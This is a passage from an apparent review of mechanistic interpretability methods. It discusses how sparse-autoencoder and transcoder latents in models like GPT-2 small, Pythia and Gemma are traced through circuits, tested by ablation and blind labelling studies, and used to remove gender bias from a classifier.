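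De-embedding head 2 also produced odd tokens, with `))**(` and "Î" among the three highest-scoring. An apostrophe activated the latent at 4.535 when it followed the expected `':`, at 1.038 when it followed `))**(`, and not at all when it followed "Î".

### Why the estimate fails between two tokens

The worst lists came from the direct path, which runs from the token's embedding to the second MLP, skipping the components in between. The apostrophe ranked 159th, behind tokens such as "inex" and "immer". Averaging the direction over the 100 strongest examples moved the apostrophe up to 87th, but "corro" and "VERY" were now among the top-ranked tokens.

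The team tested these tokens with path patching, which changes what one component receives from another while keeping everything else fixed. When they gave the second MLP the embedding of "corro" in place of the apostrophe's, the latent's activation rose by 0.11. "Corro" was therefore another odd token with a real effect, but the prediction failed for "VERY".

They then moved the embedding gradually from the apostrophe to "VERY":

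$$x(s) = x_{\text{apostrophe}} + s\,(x_{\text{VERY}} - x_{\text{apostrophe}})$$

At $s = 0$ the MLP receives the embedding of the apostrophe, and at $s = 1$ it receives the embedding of "VERY". The activation rose at first, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and began to fall.

The invented function $f(s) = 2s - 2s^2$ has the same shape. Its slope at $s = 0$ is 2, so a linear estimate predicts a rise of 2 at $s = 1$. The estimate is good for a small step, giving 0.2 at $s = 0.1$, where the true value is 0.18. But the function peaks at a value of 0.5 when $s = 0.5$ and returns to zero at $s = 1$, so the token that appeared to raise the activation by 2 has no effect.

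De-embedding relies on the same extrapolation. It scores each token by $E_t \cdot v$, which differs from $(E_t - x_{\text{apostrophe}}) \cdot v$ only by a constant, so it ranks tokens by how much the linear extrapolation predicts they would raise the latent. The team attributed the failure to tokens forming a discrete set. The model never receives an embedding halfway between an apostrophe and "VERY", so the training process doesn't train it to behave sensibly there. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small move towards "VERY", but no text can produce such a move.

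Golimblevskaia and colleagues run every candidate token through the model. This guards against false triggers like "VERY", but it doesn't help with real triggers that the scores rank too low, such as the full stop before "It is".

### Readable lists and accurate scores

The team also compared direct attribution with ablation for all five latents. For each latent, they took the 200 strongest examples and 200 from across the activation range. They set the token embedding and the attention output to zero in turn and checked whether the changes in activation matched the attributions. They made the comparison twice, first differentiating through the normalisation step and then treating its divisor as fixed.

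| Latent | Differentiating through normalisation | Divisor fixed |
|---|---|---|
| `('` | Strong agreement | Strong agreement |
| "it is" | Strong agreement | No useful agreement |
| `'t` | Good agreement | Noticeably worse |
| "is" in theology and politics | Fair agreement | Better across the range |
| Dictionary value (two layers) | Fair on the strongest examples, poor across the range | Slightly better on the strongest examples, poor across the range |

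For "it is", de-embedding the direct path with the normalisation divisor fixed gave a readable list of tokens headed by "is" and "are". When the team differentiated through normalisation instead, most of the list was unreadable, but only this version's attributions agreed with ablation. A researcher who judged the two versions by whether the tokens made sense would have chosen the one whose attributions disagreed with ablation.

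The team still recommended holding the divisor constant where possible, because the gradient through normalisation has no component along the residual vector, and in very small models a single token can make up much of that vector. The mixed results in the table mean that neither choice is safe without an ablation test.

### Attention outputs are easier to trace

The nonlinear MLP between the residual stream and the latent caused much of the trouble in these cases. SAEs trained on the output of an attention layer avoid that MLP. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Connor Kissane, Nanda and colleagues trained such SAEs on the second layer of the same two-layer model, all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and one layer of Gemma 2B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then extended the approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters.

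The SAE's input is the concatenated outputs of all the attention heads in the layer, before the layer combines them, so a latent's encoder direction splits into one piece per head. With the attention weights held fixed, the scores for each head and source token add up exactly to the latent's pre-activation, apart from constant terms, so no gradient approximation is needed. The decoder direction also splits by head. The length of one head's piece divided by the total length of all the pieces estimates how much of the latent is attributable to that head, without running the model on any text.

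Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why the heads attend where they do. Their study also can't show how often such traces change a label. Two of the researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen latents per SAE and judged about 80 per cent of those in GPT-2 small interpretable. But the displays they used listed the main source tokens beside the activating examples, so their labels include the results of tracing, and they made no labels from examples alone for comparison.

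### Induction latents

In induction, a model repeats a sequence from earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B", the model predicts "B" when "A" appears again. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a latent that does this for the token "board". If a text contains "blackboard", the latent fires on the next "black".

The latent fires on tokens that have nothing in common, so a list of them would look like noise, but the source tokens make the pattern obvious. One head in the second layer accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the latent's activation, and most of the contribution came from earlier copies of "board". For activations above 5, "board" explained over 99.9 per cent. A patching experiment showed that the latent also depended on a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token, as the known mechanism for induction requires.

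Even a careful reader could wrongly label the latent "'board' comes next", because "board" is always the next word in the examples. The latent stayed inactive on a sentence in which a student runs her fingernails down "a chalk", even though the model confidently predicts "board" there. It fired when the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. On random sequences of repeated tokens, it fired only where "board" was due to follow, so it does not detect repetition in general. The trace led to the right hypothesis and explained the mechanism, but these tests, which changed only the text, were enough to reject the alternatives.

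A pattern in the circuit also helped to label other latents. Kissane and colleagues selected 586 latents whose decoder directions drew at least 60 per cent of their length from the same head. If these were induction latents, each should predict the repetition of the token it promoted most. In texts containing that token, the latent should be inactive when the word before the token first appears and active when that word appears again. Of the 586 latents, 450 behaved this way more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 3 of 500 latents with little weight in the head.

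The head and the logit weights were therefore enough to predict when roughly three-quarters of the selected latents would fire. The head alone would not have been enough, because disabling it also switched off latents that predict underscores and variable names in code, which have nothing to do with induction.

The earlier tokens a latent draws on can also distinguish it from others whose examples look alike. In GPT-2 small, some latents that fire on repeated tokens draw on the earlier copy of the token, while an induction latent draws on the token after that copy. The label "repeated words" would fit the examples for both kinds, but the first kind signals that a word has occurred before and the second predicts what follows it.

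Latents also helped researchers interpret attention heads. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer that seemed redundant. The latents associated with one of them tended to fire when at least two tokens in a row had repeated. The researchers tested this without an SAE by changing texts so that only one token repeated. That head's average attention to the expected next token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

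### What the latents added to a known circuit

Kissane and colleagues also applied their SAEs to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the task in which the model must answer "Mary" because "John" has appeared twice. Wang and colleagues had traced how attention heads do this. Early heads detect that "John" is repeated and pass on the name and a "positional signal" that points to its first occurrence. Later heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it. Nobody knew what the positional signal consisted of.

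Hundreds of latents in the sixth layer's attention output fired at the second "John" in at least one prompt. Kissane and colleagues removed them one at a time and found three whose removal notably reduced the model's preference for "Mary". Judging by their examples and source tokens, all three fired on repeated words, depending on whether the first copy came before or after "and". This suggested that the model records the repeated name's position relative to "and" rather than its position in the sentence.

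They tested this on the original attention outputs, without the SAE. They wrote new prompts with different names and with extra text at the beginning and between the two copies of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". At the second copy of the name, they then replaced the original run's outputs from the two attention layers that contain induction heads with those from the new prompts. The model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0 per cent. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

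The result is strong evidence that the conjunction matters, but the claim that it alone determines the signal goes too far. With other replacements, the model kept between 29 per cent ("including") and 68 per cent ("plus") of its preference. The names stayed the same in all of these prompts, so they can't account for the differences. More likely, the model treats some joining words partly like "and". A related latent in an earlier layer also responded to words that had come before "or".

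The latents also changed the account of a later step. Wang and colleagues had described one group of heads as suppressing attention to the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues split one attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, as Ge and colleagues did for the "Web" latent. Eight pairs explained 62 per cent of the score's variation across 100 prompts. When the repeated name had come after "and", these pairs lowered attention to the name there. When it had come before "and", they raised attention to the name after "and", which was the correct answer. The heads therefore sometimes promote the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one.

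Here, tracing mainly corrected the existing account of the circuit rather than the labels of the latents. Ge and colleagues independently found latents related to "and" in the same task, so these latents are less likely to be a quirk of one SAE. However, Kissane and colleagues could not trace the whole circuit through latents. Replacing attention outputs with SAE reconstructions did little harm in the second to seventh layers but noticeably distorted the model's behaviour in the first layer and the later ones. They suspected the later layers need many latents for particular names, which are too rare for the SAEs to learn.

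Kissane and colleagues' tool for recursively tracing attention latents shows how such gaps can affect a trace. On "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", they started from a latent that promotes "his" and "he", traced it to the word "is", and from there to an earlier latent that fires after "Dave". This is a plausible account of how the model finds the right pronoun. But reconstruction error was the largest contributor at one step, and most of the contribution at the next came from an MLP layer, which the tool could not trace through. The path to "Dave" was therefore a real but minor part of what activated the latent.

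A clear label for a latent in this circuit also doesn't guarantee that researchers can use the latent to control the model. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs on the same task with dictionaries they had built from known properties of each sentence, namely the two names and their order. They tried to change a property by swapping a few latents in the model's activations, without relying on labels, and compared the effect with that of inserting activations from a sentence that had the desired property. The SAEs contained interpretable latents but gave less control than the dictionaries built from known properties.

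Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on sentences from the task often split a two-way distinction into many latents with no clear meaning. When two relevant properties differed even slightly in strength, the SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on web text, so their latents for "and" may not have the same failures. But their SAEs also split a two-way distinction among several latents, in more than one layer, so a correct label for one latent describes only part of how the model tracks the repeated name.

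## Reading a latent from its circuit without seeing the text

In the two-layer model, the virtual weights between latents predicted real effects on one Python prompt but not on another. The likely reason is the MLP between the latents. In the notation used earlier for MLP linearisation, the virtual weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ through an MLP is

$$d_j \cdot v = \sum_i \sigma'(r \cdot w_i)\,(w_i \cdot d_j)\,(u_i \cdot e_k)$$

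Neuron $i$ reads the earlier latent with strength $w_i \cdot d_j$ and writes to the later one with strength $u_i \cdot e_k$. Both strengths are the same for every text, but the slope $\sigma'$ varies with the neuron's total input, which any other word in the text may affect.

Suppose a latent for Polish surnames feeds two ReLU neurons, A and B, each with weight 1. A feeds a later latent with weight 2, and B feeds the same latent with weight -1. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when active and 0 when inactive, so the virtual weight between the two latents depends on which neurons the rest of the text has activated.

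| Active neurons | Virtual weight |
|---|---|
| A only | 2 |
| B only | −1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Someone who traced a prompt on which only A was active would conclude that Polish surnames excite the later latent, but on other prompts they suppress it. The average of the four values is 0.5, which matches none of them. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so the number of possible combinations is enormous.

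Dunefsky and colleagues also use Polish surnames to explain why this matters. Patching might show that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate a later latent on one prompt. But a trace of that single prompt can't show whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish latent sometimes fires without the later one.

### How a transcoder fixes the link

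Their solution was to replace each MLP layer with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output instead of rebuilding $x$. If $TC(x)$ is the transcoder's output, training minimizes

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the same sparsity penalty as in an SAE.

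When latent $j$ is active, the transcoder adds $h_j d_j$ to the residual stream. A latent $k$ in a later transcoder reads the stream along its encoder direction $e_k$. The direct contribution of $j$ to $k$ at the same token is therefore

$$h_j\,(d_j \cdot e_k)$$

The activation $h_j$ depends on the text, while the dot product depends only on the weights and so is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues call these the input-dependent and input-invariant factors. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 1.5 on a prompt where its activation is 3, and nothing where it is inactive.

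Ge and colleagues, who developed the same approach independently, explain why a transcoder keeps the links between latents fixed even though it is itself nonlinear. In an ordinary MLP, the signal from one latent to the next passes through neurons that have no clear meaning of their own, and their nonlinearity makes the link vary with the input. In a transcoder, the neurons are the latents, so the nonlinearity determines whether each latent fires but doesn't change the link between them.

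Ge and colleagues infer that if a latent's main contributor becomes active on a new text, the latent will probably fire again unless the text also activates something that suppresses it. But a contribution of 1.5 won't activate a latent whose bias is −2 unless other latents add enough to it, and the fixed link doesn't show whether they will.

The formula also leaves out the normalisation step and any route through the attention layers in between. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a later version that adds a factor for these, which they calculate on each prompt with attention weights and normalisation held constant. The factor makes the attributions more reliable, but it changes from prompt to prompt, so the full link does too.

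### What the replacement costs

A transcoder only approximates the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues tested the approximation by replacing one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. At a given level of sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and their advantage seemed to grow with the size of the model. The comparison may favour transcoders slightly, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on them and used the same rate for the SAEs. It also gives little information about the combined error when a circuit runs through several transcoders.

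"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compares the interpretability of 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's input, both for layer 15 of Pythia 410M. The latents were shuffled, and each was judged from its activating examples by someone who didn't know which dictionary it came from.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
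| of which fire on one token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The overall totals are close, but 35 of the interpretable transcoder latents seemed to depend on context, compared with 22 of the SAE latents, and tracing should matter most for context-dependent latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* later found transcoder latents clearly more interpretable than SAE latents from the same model and data. It also introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output and reproduce the MLP more accurately. Links that run through this path are also fixed, because it is linear.

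A transcoder may predict the MLP's output accurately without working the way the MLP does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder might rely on shortcuts or memorised patterns, so explanations based on it could fail on unfamiliar data. A fixed link holds for every input to the transcoder, but it describes the original model only where the transcoder matches it.

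### From single links to paths

Attention heads can also carry a latent's output to later tokens. If latent $m$ is active at position $s$, its contribution through one head to latent $k$ at position $t$ is

$$a_{ts}\,h_m(s)\,(d_m W_{OV} \cdot e_k)$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight and $h_m(s)$ is the latent's activation at the earlier position. Only the factor in brackets is independent of the text. It measures what the head would carry from $m$ to $k$ if it attended to the earlier position, but not whether the head attends there. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as given and acknowledge that their method doesn't explain them.

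To find a whole circuit, the researchers search backwards from one latent on one prompt. They calculate the direct contributions of all earlier latents and keep the $k$ largest, where $k$ is a number they choose. They then find the strongest contributors to each of these latents, which gives paths with two links, and again keep only the $k$ most important paths. They repeat this until the paths reach a chosen length, then merge the best ones into a graph in which every latent, link and path has a score.

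The search is greedy, so it never returns to a path it has dropped. Suppose 20 latents each contribute 0.1 to the target and all respond to the same opening bracket, while five other latents contribute 0.3 each. The bracket accounts for 2.0 of the activation, and the other five latents together account for 1.5. A search that keeps five latents will drop all 20 bracket latents at the first step, even though the bracket is the largest cause.

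Ge and colleagues instead prune during a single backward pass. They stop the gradient at every latent whose score falls below a threshold, so discarded latents pass no gradient back to their own causes. This method would also lose the 20 weak latents, but the scores at the starting points of the remaining graph add up to the target activation that the graph produces. Researchers can therefore see how much of the original activation is missing. In a test on 20 indirect object identification prompts, the method recovered more of the model's output than pruning after the backward pass did with circuits of the same size.

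### The blind case studies

These tools made it seem possible to label a latent without reading the texts that activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen latents from a transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the ninth of its 12 layers. They could not read any prompt and referred to prompts and tokens by index number. They could still run the model on the hidden prompts, trace circuits there, and use anything that follows from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

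They gave confirmation bias as the reason for these rules. A researcher who has seen the activating examples may look only for circuits that fit them. She may also ignore false leads that a faulty method produces, because she already knows they are wrong, and so overrate the method. In the first version of their paper, Dunefsky and colleagues gave a different reason. If researchers can understand a latent from its circuit with little information about particular prompts, they may be able to predict how the model behaves on inputs unlike any they have examined.

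The main example is latent 355. Dunefsky and colleagues took a list of the positions where it fires most strongly and chose token 37 of example 5,701, where its activation is 11.91. The path search led to that token and several earlier ones. They identified the contributing latents as follows:

| Token | Contributing latent | Evidence from the weights | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two in layer 0 | De-embeddings are variants of ";" | Semicolon |
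| 37 | One in layer 6 | Strong links from the same two latents | Semicolon |
| 36 | One in layer 0 | "1973", "1971", "1967", "1966" | Year |
| 35 | One in layer 6 | Links from two layer-0 latents, one for "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz", the other for "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston" | Surname |
| 31 | One in layer 0 | Top de-embedding is "(" | Opening bracket |

An opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested that the latent fires on semicolons between academic citations. A second hidden prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a latent whose top de-embeddings included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When the researchers then looked at the examples, the text they had traced was "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Another strong example was "(Robinson et al., 1984; Starkstein et al., 1988)".

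The label was right, but the reconstruction of the text was slightly wrong because it placed the surname at token 35, directly before the year. Token 35 must be the comma between "Poeck" and "1969", since GPT-2's tokenizer separates commas from the words before them. The surname latent in layer 6 was apparently active on the comma because attention had brought information there from the name. The latent's fixed links correctly identified the concept, but they did not show that the surname was at an earlier token. A label that specified the surname's exact position would therefore have been wrong.

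### How blind the studies were

The rules still allow a researcher to recover much of the prompt without reading it, because latents in layer 0 often respond to a single token. A researcher who knows which of these latents are active can look up their de-embeddings to identify the tokens. For latent 355, the semicolon, the year and the bracket came from layer-0 latents active on the hidden text, and only the surname required a link between two transcoder layers.

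To address this problem, Dunefsky and colleagues ran "restricted" studies, in which they could not use any information about layer-0 latents on particular prompts. They could still use the connections from layer-0 latents to later ones, which are the same for every prompt. From these they could learn which tokens tend to activate a latent in layer 6, but not which of those tokens were in the text.

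Dunefsky and colleagues list nine blind studies in their appendix, two under the ordinary rules and seven under the restricted ones, although their paper elsewhere mentions eight, six of them restricted. They counted five of the nine as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from restricted studies, although the main text describes a case under the ordinary rules.

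These nine latents were a random sample, unlike the five in the earlier study of small models, so the results allow an estimate of how often the method works, though only a very rough one. Five of the nine attempts fully succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of about 21 to 86 per cent. All nine latents came from the same layer of one small model, and the people who proposed the labels also judged whether they were right.

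Even so, the results are strong evidence that circuits contain a lot of information about what activates a latent. Someone guessing without any information would almost never arrive at "semicolons in citations", so even a success rate of one in two would be far above chance. But that rate is too low to rely on the labels without checking them, and the obvious way to check them is to look at the text.

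### Whether the circuit was necessary

The studies show that a circuit can be enough to label a latent, but not that one is necessary. A glance at the two citation examples would have given the same label for latent 355. Such examples are easy to find because Neuronpedia's online collection *gpt2sm-tres-dc* provides dashboards for the GPT-2 small transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski released.

The studies also could not show that circuits give better labels than examples do, because the researchers checked each hypothesis against the latent's strongest activating examples. Under that check, a circuit could at best produce the label that the examples would have given. If a trace had revealed an additional trigger as unexpected as the Hindi letter in the one-layer model, but no strong example contained it, the correct discovery would have looked like a mistake. To show that the circuit was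 needed, the researchers would have had to find a case where the two labels disagreed and write new prompts to test which was right.

Latent 355 would have suited such a test. The examples show that semicolons, surnames, years and brackets occur together, but not which of them the latent depends on. The trace suggests that all four contribute. The researchers could have replaced the years with page numbers, or the surnames with cities, and checked whether the latent still fired on the semicolon. That might have supported a more precise label, such as "semicolon after a year in brackets". They ended the study once the examples had confirmed the citation label, so we don't know whether the circuit contained anything a reader of the examples would have missed.

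Dunefsky and colleagues' broader aim was to understand how a model would behave on tasks nobody had foreseen. Circuits should be most valuable for this when no informative examples exist, for instance because a latent responds to something absent from the available text. But the researchers began their traces from prompts on which the latent fired. Without such prompts, they would have had no activations to trace and would have had to rely entirely on fixed links and de-embeddings. The blind studies don't test how well that would work, because even the restricted rules allowed traces through the later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens builds labels from fixed links and de-embeddings, but it keeps only tokens that activate the latent when they run the model.

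### Later blind tests

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, also uses blinding to test whether interventions suggested by a circuit have the expected effect. Annotators compared an original picture with an altered one and answered a fixed question, without knowing which intervention had produced the change.

In one experiment, the goal was to make an object appear in the colour the prompt requested. Interventions chosen from the circuit succeeded in 82.1 per cent of cases, compared with 76.7 per cent for interventions based on which latents were active together. The circuit-based interventions also destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of cases compared with 21.7 per cent. With 240 pictures for each type of intervention, the difference in successes is about 13 pictures and could be partly due to chance.

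In another experiment, the circuit's prediction that amplifying latents for emptiness would remove a cat from the picture did worse. The cat was absent from 12.5 per cent of these pictures, compared with 8.75 per cent of pictures with no intervention. Suppressing the latent for "cat" removed it every time. A single annotator judged both experiments. The design still avoids a weakness of the 2024 studies, because it checks a circuit's prediction against what the model does and includes a comparison with simpler methods.

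*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had AI agents propose what the components of a circuit do, in tasks where the correct answer was known. The study hid only which language model had written each explanation, so that the two human annotators wouldn't favour one. This protects against a different bias than hiding the text does, but the known answers are a better standard for judging explanations than activating examples are.

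*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) sets a stricter condition than the restricted case studies. A language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run the network or see its activations. The task doesn't involve SAE or transcoder latents, so the results can't show whether people could label latents this way.

### Are circuit labels circular?

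Latent 355 seems open to the objection that people can't read a circuit without the labels it is supposed to improve. The researchers had to know that an earlier latent stood for surnames before they could find that latent 355 depends on a surname latent.

The blind studies avoid circularity because their rules excluded activating examples at every stage. Dunefsky and colleagues labelled latents in layer 0 from their de-embeddings, then labelled the surname latent in layer 6 from its links to layer-0 latents. The explanation leads back to tokens, whose identity is known without interpreting the network.

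Reading a latent from its circuit works best when the latent depends on particular words. Even then, a person has to decide that "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz" are parts of Eastern European surnames rather than of any Slavic words. People make the same kind of judgement when they read activating examples, and it can go wrong in the same way. Layer-0 latents can also respond to context, because the first attention layer comes before the first MLP, and a de-embedding doesn't show that part of their input. In later layers, a latent may represent something that no list of tokens expresses well, such as "this word has occurred before". Each further step up from the tokens adds another chance to choose a label that is too broad or too narrow.

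Many researchers don't label circuits from the bottom up like this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) labels transcoder latents by hand from the inputs that activate them most, then changes their activations to verify the interpretation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates this kind of labelling for attribution graphs, which trace one prompt's input through active latents to the model's output. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five activating examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups latents with similar descriptions without using the links between them. The paper therefore uses the circuit only to choose which latents to label.

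The circularity objection applies more directly here, but the labels were still useful. Patel and colleagues tested 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which require the model to identify Texas before it can answer "Austin". Their method found a group of latents for the intermediate place in 97 of the prompts. In two of the other three, it missed relevant latents, and in the third, the graph contained none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

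Interventions like these can avoid the circularity without de-embeddings, because they test whether the latents have an effect that fits their label, but they don't determine the label's exact wording. If suppressing a group labelled "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely, the group could also represent "Texan cities" or "the state that contains Dallas". On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show structure that earlier research had found in the model. Patel and colleagues suggest that a better method would also use the prompt and the surrounding latents in the graph, as people do when they interpret circuits by hand.

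## Finding a latent's role from a behaviour

Patel and colleagues started from a prompt and the model's answer, and labelled the latents in between. Many circuit researchers likewise start from a behaviour, such as the model picking "are" over "is", and work back to the latents that contributed to it. This shows a latent's role in one behaviour, though the latent may have other roles on other texts.

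### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built such circuits from SAE latents in the language models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They first chose a metric $m$ that measures the behaviour. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

Researchers then place SAEs throughout the model and write each activation vector as a sum of latents plus the reconstruction error. With the error included, the model computes exactly what it did before. Every latent and every error at each token position becomes a node in the circuit. Ge and colleagues remove error terms from their circuits, but Marks and colleagues keep them, so readers can see how much of the behaviour depends on activity that the latents don't capture.

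A node's score is the estimated change in $m$ when the node takes its value from the other prompt. Attribution patching estimated this well for most nodes but underestimated it in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so the researchers used integrated gradients instead. They averaged the scores over many prompts and kept the nodes with a large effect in either direction.

The score of the edge from a node $u$ to a later node $d$ is

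$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u' - u)$$

where $u'$ is the value of $u$ on the other prompt. The middle factor covers only the direct effect of $u$ on $d$, with every node between them held constant. Suppose a latent for plural nouns falls by 2 when patched. Each unit of it directly adds 0.5 to a latent for plural verbs, and each unit of that latent raises $m$ by 0.4. The edge then scores $0.4 \times 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.4$.

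If all the prompts follow one template, a latent counts as a separate node at each position. In ordinary text, positions don't line up from one example to the next, so the researchers add up a latent's effects over the whole text. A latent that did one thing at the subject and another at the verb would then have a single score, which might not describe either role.

To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculate

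$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half. The comparison favours the SAE circuits, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. When the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance on the task dropped severely. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, since those layers mostly process particular words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

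### What an agreement circuit adds to a label

Marks and colleagues labelled smaller circuits by hand for sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has". The circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. In both models, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

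Gemma also has latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase whose main noun is plural, except on any singular phrase inside it. The words that activate such a latent have little in common except their place in the sentence. People tend to miss such patterns. When Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe latents from Pythia, the descriptions often named a shared subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". Knowing that a latent affects the choice between "has" and "have" gives people a reason to check for grammatical number.

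The same people rated how interpretable each latent was from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8, the 30 most influential latents in the agreement task averaged 62.3, and those in a task about biographies averaged 81.5. Latents that matter to a chosen behaviour seem easier to label than most, so success in labelling them may not carry over to the rest of a dictionary.

The researchers also grouped passages automatically by what happened inside Pythia when it predicted the next token. One group contained numbered sequences, such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3, Step", where the next token is the next number. The circuit contained latents that recognise when a word such as "Step" has recurred and copy the number that followed it last time. Other latents add one to a number. The label "next number in a list" would fit the texts and what these latents do together, but it is wrong for the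 ones that copy.

### Removing latents that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues used their circuits to correct a biased classifier, with a procedure they call SHIFT. They find the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, have a person inspect each latent in it, and zero out the latents that seem irrelevant to the task. They may then retrain the classifier on its original data.

The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

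The circuit contained 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant. For example, they removed a latent that fires on words related to women in biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", and they kept one that fires on "nurse" and "RN".

The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that matched the person's gender, where 50 means it did not use gender. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

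| Classifier | Job: Pythia | Job: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
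| Keyword method | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though gender perfectly predicted profession in all the labelled data SHIFT used. The keyword method, which compares each biography with 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", needs no SAE and came fairly close in Gemma.

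In SHIFT, the researchers used the circuit to choose which latents to inspect, but they judged each one from its activating examples and logit weights on Neuronpedia. The labels didn't have to be precise, because the researchers only had to decide whether a latent concerned gender or work.

The results don't clearly show how much the person's judgement contributed. In Gemma, Marks and colleagues removed all but three of the latents in the circuit, and removing all 46 might have worked about as well before retraining. The random control doesn't settle this, since most latents in a dictionary probably have no influence on the classifier. They also tried removing the same number of latents from the circuit, chosen because they contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. The results were similar, but any two selections of 43 latents out of 46 share at least 40. Pythia is a better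 test of the person's judgement because 12 latents were left in the circuit, and the person's selection gave higher accuracy for the worst group in that model.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic with a new kind of transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

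$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven links in which every latent represented Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders replaced those latents with ones in the first layer. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model, these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, so a latent's place in the graph may be misleading.

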